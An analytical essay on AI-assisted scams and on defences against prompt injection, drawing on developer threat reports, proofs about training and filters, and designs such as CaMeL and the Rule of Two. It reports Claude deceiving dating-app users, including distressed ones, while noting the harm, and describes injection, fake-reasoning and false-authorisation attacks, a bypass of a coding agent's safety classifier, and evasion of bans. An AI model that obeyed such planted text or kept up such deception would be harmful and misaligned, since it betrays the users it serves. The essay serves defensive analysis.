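OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI divides a scam into the "ping" (contacting a target), the "zing" (making the target excited or afraid) and the "sting" (taking the money).

For the ping, the Poipet scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to people on WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenAI could see the drafts but not who received them. In another Cambodian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) calls "Date Bait", scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service and paid social networks to show them to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people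 responded. A social network that refused the advertisements could therefore have stopped much of the scam, whoever wrote the advertisements.

An AI developer gets its best view of a scam during the zing. The Date Bait advertisements led targets to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist and then to Telegram, where human scammers worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to pay for a series of "missions". Scammers who need a translation have to paste in the victim's messages as well as their own replies, so the developer may see both sides of the conversation.

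During the sting, the money moves through banks and payment apps, where the developer can't see it. But the scammers still used ChatGPT at this stage. The Poipet network used it to produce images of forged passports and legal notices, and the Date Bait scammers used it to generate daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim in a final payment. A bank can delay or refuse the transfer, but it may see only a customer sending money to someone new.

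None of these stages requires AI. Romance scams are much older than ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) found that the scam networks the company had banned that year mainly used AI to do familiar work faster, most often translation. Even if a developer stopped every scammer from using its product, many would continue more slowly or with worse grammar. Hardening can therefore prevent at most the additional harm that AI makes possible, which is smaller than the total harm done by scammers who use AI.

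### What developers found and what happened next

OpenAI began investigating the Poipet network after a tip from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. Judging by the scammers' own messages, they may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total loss.

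The evidence on Date Bait has the same weakness. OpenAI writes that the operation was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its estimate of the impact relies mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. They seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. The true figure could be lower, since scammers might exaggerate their takings to please a supervisor, or higher, since they might discuss only some of their victims with ChatGPT.

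Anthropic could measure activity more directly in a case from April 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. About three quarters of the profiles were Claude playing invented people. The rest were real people paid to make video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting past a quota. Anthropic banned the accounts, alerted other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps.

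Anthropic does not report how much users paid, so this case has a precise count of messages but no figure for losses. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how much fraud each group committed after the bans. If WhatsApp can recognise the Poipet network's accounts, it could compare how many strangers they contacted in the month before OpenAI's ban and the month after.

### When a fraudulent request looks honest

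A developer cannot block a fraudulent request by its wording without also blocking honest people who use the same words. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that scammers posing as hiring managers asked Claude to make their poorly written messages sound like a native speaker's. Genuine recruiters who work in a second language make the same request. A filter that reads only the text must either let the scammers through or refuse the recruiters, and more training can't solve this because nothing in the text separates them.

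The dating apps show the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The studio's standing instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled.

However, developers can look beyond a single request to everything an account has done, connect it with other accounts, and act on tips from companies that see another part of the scam. Criminals also make some requests that reveal what they are doing. Some Date Bait workers asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer", and the operation's reports on how much to take from each victim were clear evidence of fraud. In "False Witness", a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover money for fraud victims, the most common request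 was for translation, but some users also made forged bar association membership cards. A developer that misses the translations can still catch the forgeries and ban the account responsible for both.

Developers can also set rules that a fraudster has to break. Anthropic's Usage Policy requires consumer chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and its guidelines for Claude don't allow a business to make Claude deny this to someone who sincerely asks. The dating studio broke these rules by instructing its characters never to reveal that they were automated, and a filter could look for such instructions. The filter would sometimes flag honest role-play apps, which may tell a character to stay in role because the app has already told users that it is an AI. A fraudster could leave the instruction out and rely on the app's advertising to deceive people, though Claude might then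 tell the truth to anyone who asked.

In a few of the sampled exchanges, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude also noted the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character, so some failures were not due to a lack of evidence. Looking at whole accounts should catch many scams that a text filter would miss, but a pattern takes time to build up, and the first victims may have paid by then. It also works less well if criminals spread their requests over many accounts or several companies' products.

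### What a stricter filter costs

Suppose people send an AI product 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are fraudulent. The developer can choose between two filter settings. The looser one detects 95% of fraudulent requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of honest ones. The stricter one detects 99% but wrongly blocks 1%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests stopped | 9,500 | 9,900 | 400 |
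| Fraudulent requests missed | 500 | 100 | −400 |
| Honest requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 900,000 |
| Honest requests blocked per fraudulent one stopped | about 11 | about 101 | about 2,250 |

Fraud is so rare here that even the looser setting blocks about eleven honest requests for each fraudulent one. Tightening the filter blocks 400 more fraudulent requests, but also about 2,250 more honest ones for each of those 400.

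If each wrongly blocked request costs an honest user a dollar's worth of time, the looser setting is worthwhile when stopping a fraudulent request saves victims more than about $10.50 on average. Moving to the stricter setting is worthwhile only if each additional request it stops saves more than $2,250. Few single requests do that much damage. The dating apps sent up to 94 messages per person in two weeks, so blocking one message would rarely have saved all the money a user would have spent. Stopping a request is worth more if it leads the developer to an account that has been defrauding hundreds of people.

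The trade-off also improves if the developer has better evidence. The developer could send the roughly 109,500 requests flagged by the looser setting to a second check that uses the account's history, instead of blocking them all. If that check confirmed 90% of the fraudulent requests and cleared 99% of the honest ones, the system would stop 8,550 fraudulent requests and block about 1,000 honest ones. Detection would fall from 95% to 85.5%, but honest users would get a hundredth as many refusals. A second check of the text alone would not do nearly as well, because it would be based on the same recruiters' messages as the first.

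A mistaken ban is more serious than a refused request. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million accounts banned on all grounds in the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Anthropic therefore overturned about 4% of appealed bans, or roughly 0.14% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans is probably higher than 0.14%, because many honest users never appeal and reviewers may wrongly reject those who do.

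In November 2026, ChatGPT users, some paying $200 a month, complained that OpenAI had banned them without warning and that they had lost their saved conversations. One said OpenAI had rejected an appeal in about a minute. The Russian article *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) ("ChatGPT users complain of sudden account bans without warning") notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people were banned or how many bans were mistakes.

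### Whether the last cases are worth stopping

The payments writer McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, applies the same reasoning to shops that unknowingly accept stolen cards. An online shop could investigate every buyer as thoroughly as a company investigates an accountant before hiring one. That would prevent almost all fraud, but the shop would also sell very little. A sensible shop adds checks only while each new one saves more in fraud than it costs in lost sales and staff time, so it stops well before fraud reaches zero.

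That point differs between businesses. A video game company loses little when someone buys a copy with a stolen card, so it may accept a lot of fraud to keep its checkout simple. A shop that sells expensive phones on a small margin has to be much more careful. By this reasoning, an AI developer should accept more false alarms when a forbidden request could help someone steal a pension than when it could at most produce a misleading advertisement.

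McKenzie's argument works well for shops because card rules usually make the shop that accepted a stolen card bear the loss. The shop also loses money when it turns honest customers away, so it has reason to balance the two. An AI developer may likewise lose subscribers if it refuses too many honest requests, but the losses from fraud may fall on people who were never its customers, such as a tenant who pays a false landlord. Suppose a new check would cost the developer $1 million in lost business and save strangers $3 million. Society would gain $2 million, but a developer that considered only its own accounts would reject the check.

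McKenzie recognises this problem. He writes that some firms can "spend other people's risk budgets", gives identity theft as an example, and thinks regulation can help. A rule that made AI developers pay part of the losses would bring their interests closer to the public's, but someone would first have to show that a particular product contributed to a particular loss.

One can also accept that the best amount of fraud is above zero and still think there is far too much of it. A podcast on fraud against the US government, Complex Systems' *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, suggests that fairly routine work could prevent tens of billions of dollars of fraud. AI developers may be able to make similarly routine improvements. A developer that still allows openly fraudulent requests, such as those for forged membership cards, can reduce fraud by blocking them, without troubling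 many honest users.

### Where banned users go

A person whose account is banned can open another. OpenAI reports that scammers, especially large scam centres, very often try to start again with a few changes after being disrupted. Outside fraud, Anthropic reports that in May 2026 it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, then altered the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

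Resellers make this easier. The dating studio bought much of its access through Chinese proxy services, which supply accounts in bulk and replace banned ones. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, worked with the Associated Press to examine two sets of software tools used in Southeast Asian scam compounds. It found that a network of companies had built leading AI models into such tools. A scammer who uses one may not need an account with the AI developer. If the developer bans the tool's supplier, it may cut off many scammers at once, at least until the supplier finds another model.

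Many criminals already have access to a second model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the groups the company banned increasingly seemed to use several models. Criminals can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't ban these users or update their copies, so later hardening does not affect those copies.

This is why a count of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many. Neither total separates fraud from other reasons for a ban, and the rise might reflect better detection, more misuse or the same people opening accounts faster. Anthropic had also widened its description of the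 reasons for a ban to include breaches of its terms of service and of its limits on which countries may use Claude.

But displacement does not cancel the whole benefit of a ban unless everyone moves and the replacement works just as well. Suppose scammers cause $10 million of losses a year with the help of one product. After a crackdown, 70% of them move to another product, with which they steal 80% as much as before, and the rest give up. Losses fall to

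$10 million × 0.7 × 0.8 = $5.6 million

Total harm has fallen by 44%, although the developer's figures would show a fall of 100%. Nobody has published the two percentages needed to calculate this for a real crackdown.

Some evidence suggests that the alternatives are less attractive. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, even though China's wider strategy for such operations favours Chinese open-weight models run locally. OpenAI does not know why they did so, but they presumably thought ChatGPT was worth the extra effort. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, the company's classifiers confined a researcher to its weakest models, which helped him much less than newer ones would have.

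Both cases involve more demanding work than most scams. A scammer who needs translations and friendly messages can probably get by with a weaker model, so he loses little by switching after a ban. Bans should do more damage to an operation like the dating studio's, which needed thousands of characters to hold conversations at the same time. Rebuilding such a system takes money and staff, which may make attacks unprofitable for some groups. Cheap labour weakens this effect. OpenAI found signs that some workers in the Poipet network were victims of trafficking, and a gang that can force people to work may not need much automation.

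### What happened when card payments became safer

Payment cards offer a longer record of what happens when an industry hardens its defences. Since 2020, European rules have required "strong customer authentication" for many electronic payments. The payer has to prove his identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to his phone, so a thief who has only the card number should fail.

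The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) concluded that authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, especially with cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) reports that authenticated card payments were far less vulnerable than unauthenticated ones, and that card fraud was 17 times higher on some cross-border payments. Part of that gap may exist because shops outside Europe don't always have to follow the European rules.

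These comparisons are observational, and payments that skip authentication also differ from other payments in other ways. According to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*, small contactless payments made up 79% of card transactions without strong authentication in 2024. A thief may like them because they need no code, but he can't steal much with each one. Comparing them with large online purchases therefore mixes the effect of authentication with the effect of payment type.

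Total losses from payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) still rose, from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. The fraud rate stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, or about €2 in every €100,000. Any rate from 0.0015% to 0.0025% would round to that figure, so the true rate could have risen or fallen substantially without changing the published one.

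Most of the growth was in credit transfers, in which a customer sends money directly from a bank account. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts credit transfer fraud at €2.5 billion, up 24%, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) gives €2.2 billion for credit transfers. By either figure, credit transfers account for more than half of the total.

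Credit transfers have a lower fraud rate than cards. The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives rates for the first half of 2023 of 0.031% of value for cards and 0.001% for credit transfers. Transfers still produce a larger total loss because people and companies move far more money through them.

The EBA and ECB also found that criminals increasingly manipulate the payer. Someone who believes he is paying his landlord, or investing with a woman he met online, will enter the password and the code himself. Authentication confirms that the account's owner made the payment, but not that he understood whom he was paying. The bank receives a valid instruction with no visible sign of fraud, much like an AI filter reading a recruiter's message.

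Authentication may have driven some thieves from card fraud to manipulation. The timing fits, and a thief who can't use stolen card numbers has a reason to try something else. But the totals don't track individual criminals, and others may have started with manipulation because that kind of fraud was growing anyway. Either way, the rise in total fraud doesn't mean that authentication failed. Without it, criminals might have continued to steal from cards while also learning to manipulate people.

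### Why loss totals cannot settle the question for AI

If hardening AI products greatly reduced fraud, the drop might show up in official loss figures, though these count different things depending on their source. The European total of €4.2 billion comes from payment companies' reports. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center adds up losses that victims report, and in Britain the trade body UK Finance collects figures from banks. The FBI's total omits victims who are too embarrassed to complain, and a total compiled by banks may omit those who send cryptocurrency.

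Victims and banks cannot reliably tell which scams used AI. A victim sees a fluent message, but not whether a person, ChatGPT or an open-weight model wrote it, and the bank sees only the payment. Even a perfect record of AI use would not show how much of a loss AI had caused, since the scammer might have succeeded without it.

Losses also change for many other reasons, such as people making more payments, banks introducing new checks, social networks removing fraudulent advertisements, and police raiding scam compounds. A single ban has a tiny effect by comparison. If Date Bait took $5,000 a day, it would take about $1.8 million a year. Even if all its victims had lived in Europe, shutting it down would have reduced the European total by about 0.04%. That total grew by €700 million in one year, nearly 400 times as much as Date Bait would have taken.

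AI also helps potential victims. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than scammers used it to run them. These counts don't measure how much fraud ChatGPT prevents or assists, because one scammer's request may produce a message for thousands of people, while someone who asks about a suspicious text may never have intended to reply. An overly strict filter could also do harm by refusing to discuss a fraudulent message with the person who received it.

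Official losses could therefore rise or fall whether or not hardening prevented much fraud. To find out whether AI developers' efforts had contributed to the change, investigators would have to trace a sample of scams back to the tools used in them, which would require victims' reports, bank records, messaging companies' data and AI developers' logs. The cooperation between WhatsApp and OpenAI over Poipet shows that companies can already connect some of these records, at least for a single network.

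## Whether any design could rule successful attacks out

Nobody can build an AI product that only honest people use, because a fraudster can send exactly the same request as an honest customer. In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, such as a person who plants instructions in an email that an agent reads. A developer might be able to build an agent that is unaffected by what such outsiders write, but OpenAI compares prompt injection with scams and thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever fully solve it.

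That forecast could mean that every defence found so far is incomplete. Researchers can show this by breaking the defences one by one, as Nasr and colleagues did with most of the 12 they tested. But the next defence might still withstand attacks.

It could also mean that no defence of a certain type, such as training or filtering, can ever block every attack. Establishing that takes a mathematical proof, because breaking many defences of that type doesn't show that all of them can be broken. The proof applies only to products that fit its assumptions.

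The claim could also mean that no useful product can ever be free of the risk. A proof of this would have to cover every possible design, because a single useful product with a sound guarantee would refute it. The proof would also have to define "useful". An agent that never reads anything from strangers is immune to indirect injection, but it would be of little use for managing email.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's argument

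In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its reasons for doubting that developers can fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two, as NIST does, is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists.

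His argument starts from the premise that a database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can keep them apart. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's entry to the database separately, as a value, so the database cannot run the entry as a command, whatever it contains. SQL injection was once common on websites and is now rare, which supports this premise.

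The next premise is that current language models make no such distinction. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's text as one sequence.

Developers label which parts of the stream come from the user and which from elsewhere, but the labels are tokens too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who independently discovered the same fake-reasoning attack as GPT-Red, found that models rely more on the style of text than on its label to identify the speaker (Willison, 2026). When they reworded their attacks to look less like a model's own reasoning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would see the same meaning. This is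 good evidence for the premise for current models, but a future model might receive the source of each word through a separate channel that no text could imitate.

David C observes that the usual defences all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. Developers try to detect injections, train models to prioritise instructions over data, or mark the data more clearly. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

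The conclusion also assumes that a distinction learned through training always has gaps. This is plausible, and nobody can yet inspect a large model and show that it has no such gaps. But the argument does not indicate how big the gaps are. Gray Swan's attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, although both models read a single stream. The NCSC's premises therefore explain why training offers no guarantee, but they don't imply that it achieves little.

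David C accepts this, since he recommends making attacks harder and watching for failed attempts. But his main advice is to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, and to use ordinary software to restrict what the deceived model can do. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its greater privileges. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A model that has read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

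### A proof about training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes bad behaviour rare without removing it cannot make a model safe against every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two writers:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The model's distribution over possible texts, P, is a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The bad component has weight α before anyone writes a prompt, and training can make α extremely small.

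The proof assumes that α is above zero and that the bad component behaves badly whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components produce text different enough to tell apart. On average, each sentence typical of the bad component must provide at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, that the bad component is producing the text.

A prompt works on the mixture like evidence on a detective who begins almost certain of a suspect's innocence. Each sentence that fits the bad component multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β. After n sentences the odds have risen from roughly α to roughly α × e^(βn), and for a long enough prompt this exceeds any number. Wolf and colleagues show that a prompt of

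(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of a level that counts as bad. They score behaviour from −1 to +1.

Their experiments on Meta's Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With 20 for ln(1/α), 10 for β and 0.1 for ε, the formula gives about 2.4, so a three-sentence prompt is enough even though the bad component started with a weight of two in a billion. If further training made that component a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need about 0.7 more sentences. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers would add the same amount. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the conversation helps more because, under some additional assumptions, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the instruction's length.

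Wolf and colleagues also found hints that training a model to behave well can be counterproductive. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for a Llama model with this training than for one without it. They conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and so easier to bring out. They could not extract a real model's components, so they used a copy they had trained to misbehave in place of the bad component. They tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from theft.

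The theorem does not apply if training removes the bad behaviour completely, though nobody knows how to verify that it has. A strict limit on prompt length could also protect the model. The main result concerns an attacker who writes the whole prompt, so it fits jailbreaks better than attacks that plant an email among a user's other messages.

The theorem covers only what the model writes, which is its largest limitation for a product with safeguards around the model. A filter can withhold a bad answer, whereas a system that picks the best of 1,000 answers must return one even if all of them are bad. A model may also try to send a resignation letter, but the letter won't be sent if the software that carries out the model's orders lacks permission to send it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee from this kind of training alone, but leaves open whether a whole product could have one.

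### Proofs about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that check prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. If time-lock puzzles exist, there can be models for which no such filter can distinguish every harmful prompt from innocent ones. These puzzles are a cryptographic method of hiding a message so that reading it takes a known amount of computation. A model may have enough computing power to read a request hidden this way when its filter does not.

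Developers do want filters that use little compute, such as Anthropic's probe. But the theorem proves only that such models can exist, and today's products may not be among them. It also covers only filters that see just the prompt, while Anthropic's classifiers examine the answer too.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) analyzes a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. If the wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, it can only slightly change an unsafe prompt that is almost identical to a safe one. Under some further conditions, this means some prompts stay unsafe after rewriting. The result doesn't apply to a filter that blocks everything past a threshold, because such a filter can allow one prompt and block another that is almost identical. However, it will probably block some harmless prompts near the border between safe and unsafe.

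### True and false claims that look alike

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) comes closer than the other proofs to arguing that no useful agent can be free of the risk of prompt injection. In its example, an agent that handles expenses reads an email in which someone asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true, and even perfect separation of instructions from data would not establish whether it is.

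The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one an attack. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both, so it carries out a share p of the attacks and refuses a share 1 − p of the honest requests. These two error rates add up to 100% under any policy, so the developer can lower one only by raising the other.

The proof does not show that such pairs always exist. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, the two situations no longer look identical. The result therefore applies to an agent that acts alone on claims it cannot check. A human clerk who received the same email would have the same difficulty, so OpenAI's comparison with scams seems right here. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue less formally that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them.

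Their experiments suggest that training a model to resist planted commands may not prepare it for false claims. They gave an email assistant permission only to read and summarise, then showed it emails that falsely said it was authorised to reply. A Llama model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of them. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 88.2%. Two of Meta's injection filters were little better than chance, or worse, at distinguishing these emails from near-identical ones without the false claim.

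Clear limits worked much better. In another test, a colleague's message asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to contact an outsider, which was not permitted. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed his approval, the rates fell to zero and 12%. The test had only 100 scenarios, and the limit was an instruction that the model could ignore, as GPT-5.2 sometimes did. Software that enforced the limit would have blocked the messages.

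### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, enforces limits in this way. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The system works as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short computer program: fetch the latest email, find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder there.
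2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees the email.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these record where a value came from and who may read it. Because the address came from an untrusted email, it counts as untrusted too.
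5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If it belongs to a trusted contact, the reminder goes out. If it doesn't, the system can ask the user.

Suppose the email contains the planted text from OpenAI's Atlas demonstration, which tells the agent to resign on the user's behalf. The text may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return an address. The plan has no step for writing a resignation letter, and the email cannot add one.

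A cleverer attacker might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. This would have worked against an earlier design by Willison, which also had two models but no tags. The same trick still works on CaMeL's quarantined model, but the policy catches the unfamiliar address before anything leaves the account.

The guarantee is that untrusted text cannot change the plan and that data goes only where the policies allow. Unlike a hardened model's attack success rate, this guarantee does not depend on how the attacker words the text, so a thousand attempts at a forbidden action are no more likely to succeed than one.

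Researchers have since proved a related guarantee using software that checks each step of a proof. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an agent can be completely defended against a defined class of attacks, however the model behaves, by taking away the tools an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text and never giving them back. The proof does not cover a model that decides when to obey an injection by looking at a secret, a tool whose reply depends on how the agent calls it, or an untrusted planner. It also does not count leaks that the user's own plan would have caused. An agent defended this way may be unable to send anything after reading its first email.

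### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" claims that its defense, CaMeL, "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but says that prompt injections are still not solved. One reason is that somebody has to write and update the security policies. Another is that users who are constantly asked for approval start to agree to everything.

The design also makes agents less useful. A user who asks an agent to handle his inbox wants the emails to determine what it does next, but CaMeL is designed to prevent that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent isolated from outside content would ignore the department head's approval even if it were real. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a related paper by 11 researchers that openly acknowledges this tradeoff and accepts it. The paper's designs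 gain security by preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also raises some doubt about the guarantee. It criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because some features of the language make it hard to check in advance where data will flow. It still recommends CaMeL to businesses that cannot retrain a model themselves.

Several attacks remain possible even if CaMeL works as intended. Planted text could make the quarantined model return a false summary, which the user then believes. It could also substitute the address of another trusted contact, and the policy would let the reminder through. A tired user might approve the attacker's address. CaMeL also doesn't prevent misuse by its own user.

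### The Rule of Two and restricted modes

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler limit. Within one session, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule builds on Willison's account of what EchoLeak and similar attacks had in common.

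Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker wants to use to steal a user's messages. The developer could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each message to a new recipient. Any one of these would stop the attack. When OpenAI's Atlas agent sent the resignation letter, it had all three of the properties the rule restricts.

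Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule is also not meant to stop milder harm, such as false information in an answer. It is a poor fit for some of the most attractive uses, because an agent that works in the background is of little use if it keeps stopping for approval.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode similarly restricts the ways data can leave. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages in this mode, so an injected instruction can't send data out by requesting a page from an attacker's site. An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

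OpenAI says most users do not need the mode, so most probably leave it off. Willison (2026) welcomed it but pointed out that it implies ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect data against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied in effect that losing features is worthwhile only for people at unusual risk.

Adoption is therefore partial. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to verify whom an agent acts for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds. Anthropic lets Claude's web-reading tool open only certain addresses. These included links that the tool found on pages it had already opened, and a researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Fixed rules can fail too, but Anthropic could close this hole by removing a permission, without retraining a model.

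### Whether hardening justifies broad permissions

Meanwhile, Anthropic gave its coding agent more freedom in August 2026 by making "auto mode" the default in most Claude Code plans. In this mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval and blocks actions it flags as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* frames the question as whether the classifier is at least as safe as an average user clicking through requests.

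Anthropic's evidence on that question is strong. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one of the agent's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands, so people missed nearly eight times as many. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

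The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios, so if attempts in the same scenario tend to fail together, up to about 4% of scenarios could have a weakness by the rule of three. Willison wants more independent confirmation and notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to bypass auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, though it did not rely on the model following planted instructions.

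Willison argues that a filter which stops 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If developers had accepted a 1% failure rate against SQL injection, he writes, attackers would have broken into their systems almost at once. He trusts a sandbox, a closed environment with fixed limits on files and network connections, far more than a classifier that usually makes the right decision. Willison (2025) also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

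About 2,000 people sent 6,000 attacks to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none got it to reveal its secret. Willison took this as a sign that training had made attacks much harder, but he still advised against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic and Willison are partly answering different questions. Anthropic finds that its classifier does better than a distracted person, but its figures don't address Willison's comparison with a sandbox. A filter that stops 99% of attacks prevents most of the loss from criminals who try each target once, but it does much less to protect a company with a secret worth stealing, because attackers will keep trying.

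Hardening can also increase risk if developers use it to justify wider permissions. Suppose attacks succeed a tenth as often, and the developer then lets the agent reach accounts where each successful attack does twenty times as much damage. If the number of attempts stays the same, the expected damage doubles, whereas it would have fallen by 90% under the old permissions.

### Whether "unsolvable" excuses early release

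If prompt injection can never be fully solved, a developer can release a vulnerable agent and treat each breach as unavoidable. Critics can fairly object that the developer chose to give the agent access to email and bank accounts without being able to protect them. In an essay that Willison (2025) discusses, Rehberger argues that AI companies are repeating a pattern sociologists found in NASA's conduct before the Challenger disaster, in which an organisation comes to regard a risk as normal because nothing has gone wrong. He says companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

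The history of SQL injection gives some support to the charge. David C notes that researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but that it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to rely on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

OpenAI replies that connected products are more helpful, that some people are comfortable with the risk, and that users should be able to decide for themselves. It concedes that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address some of these risks, and it labels the features concerned "Elevated Risk". A developer could add that requiring perfect security would mean never releasing an agent, and that banks and email are not held to that standard.

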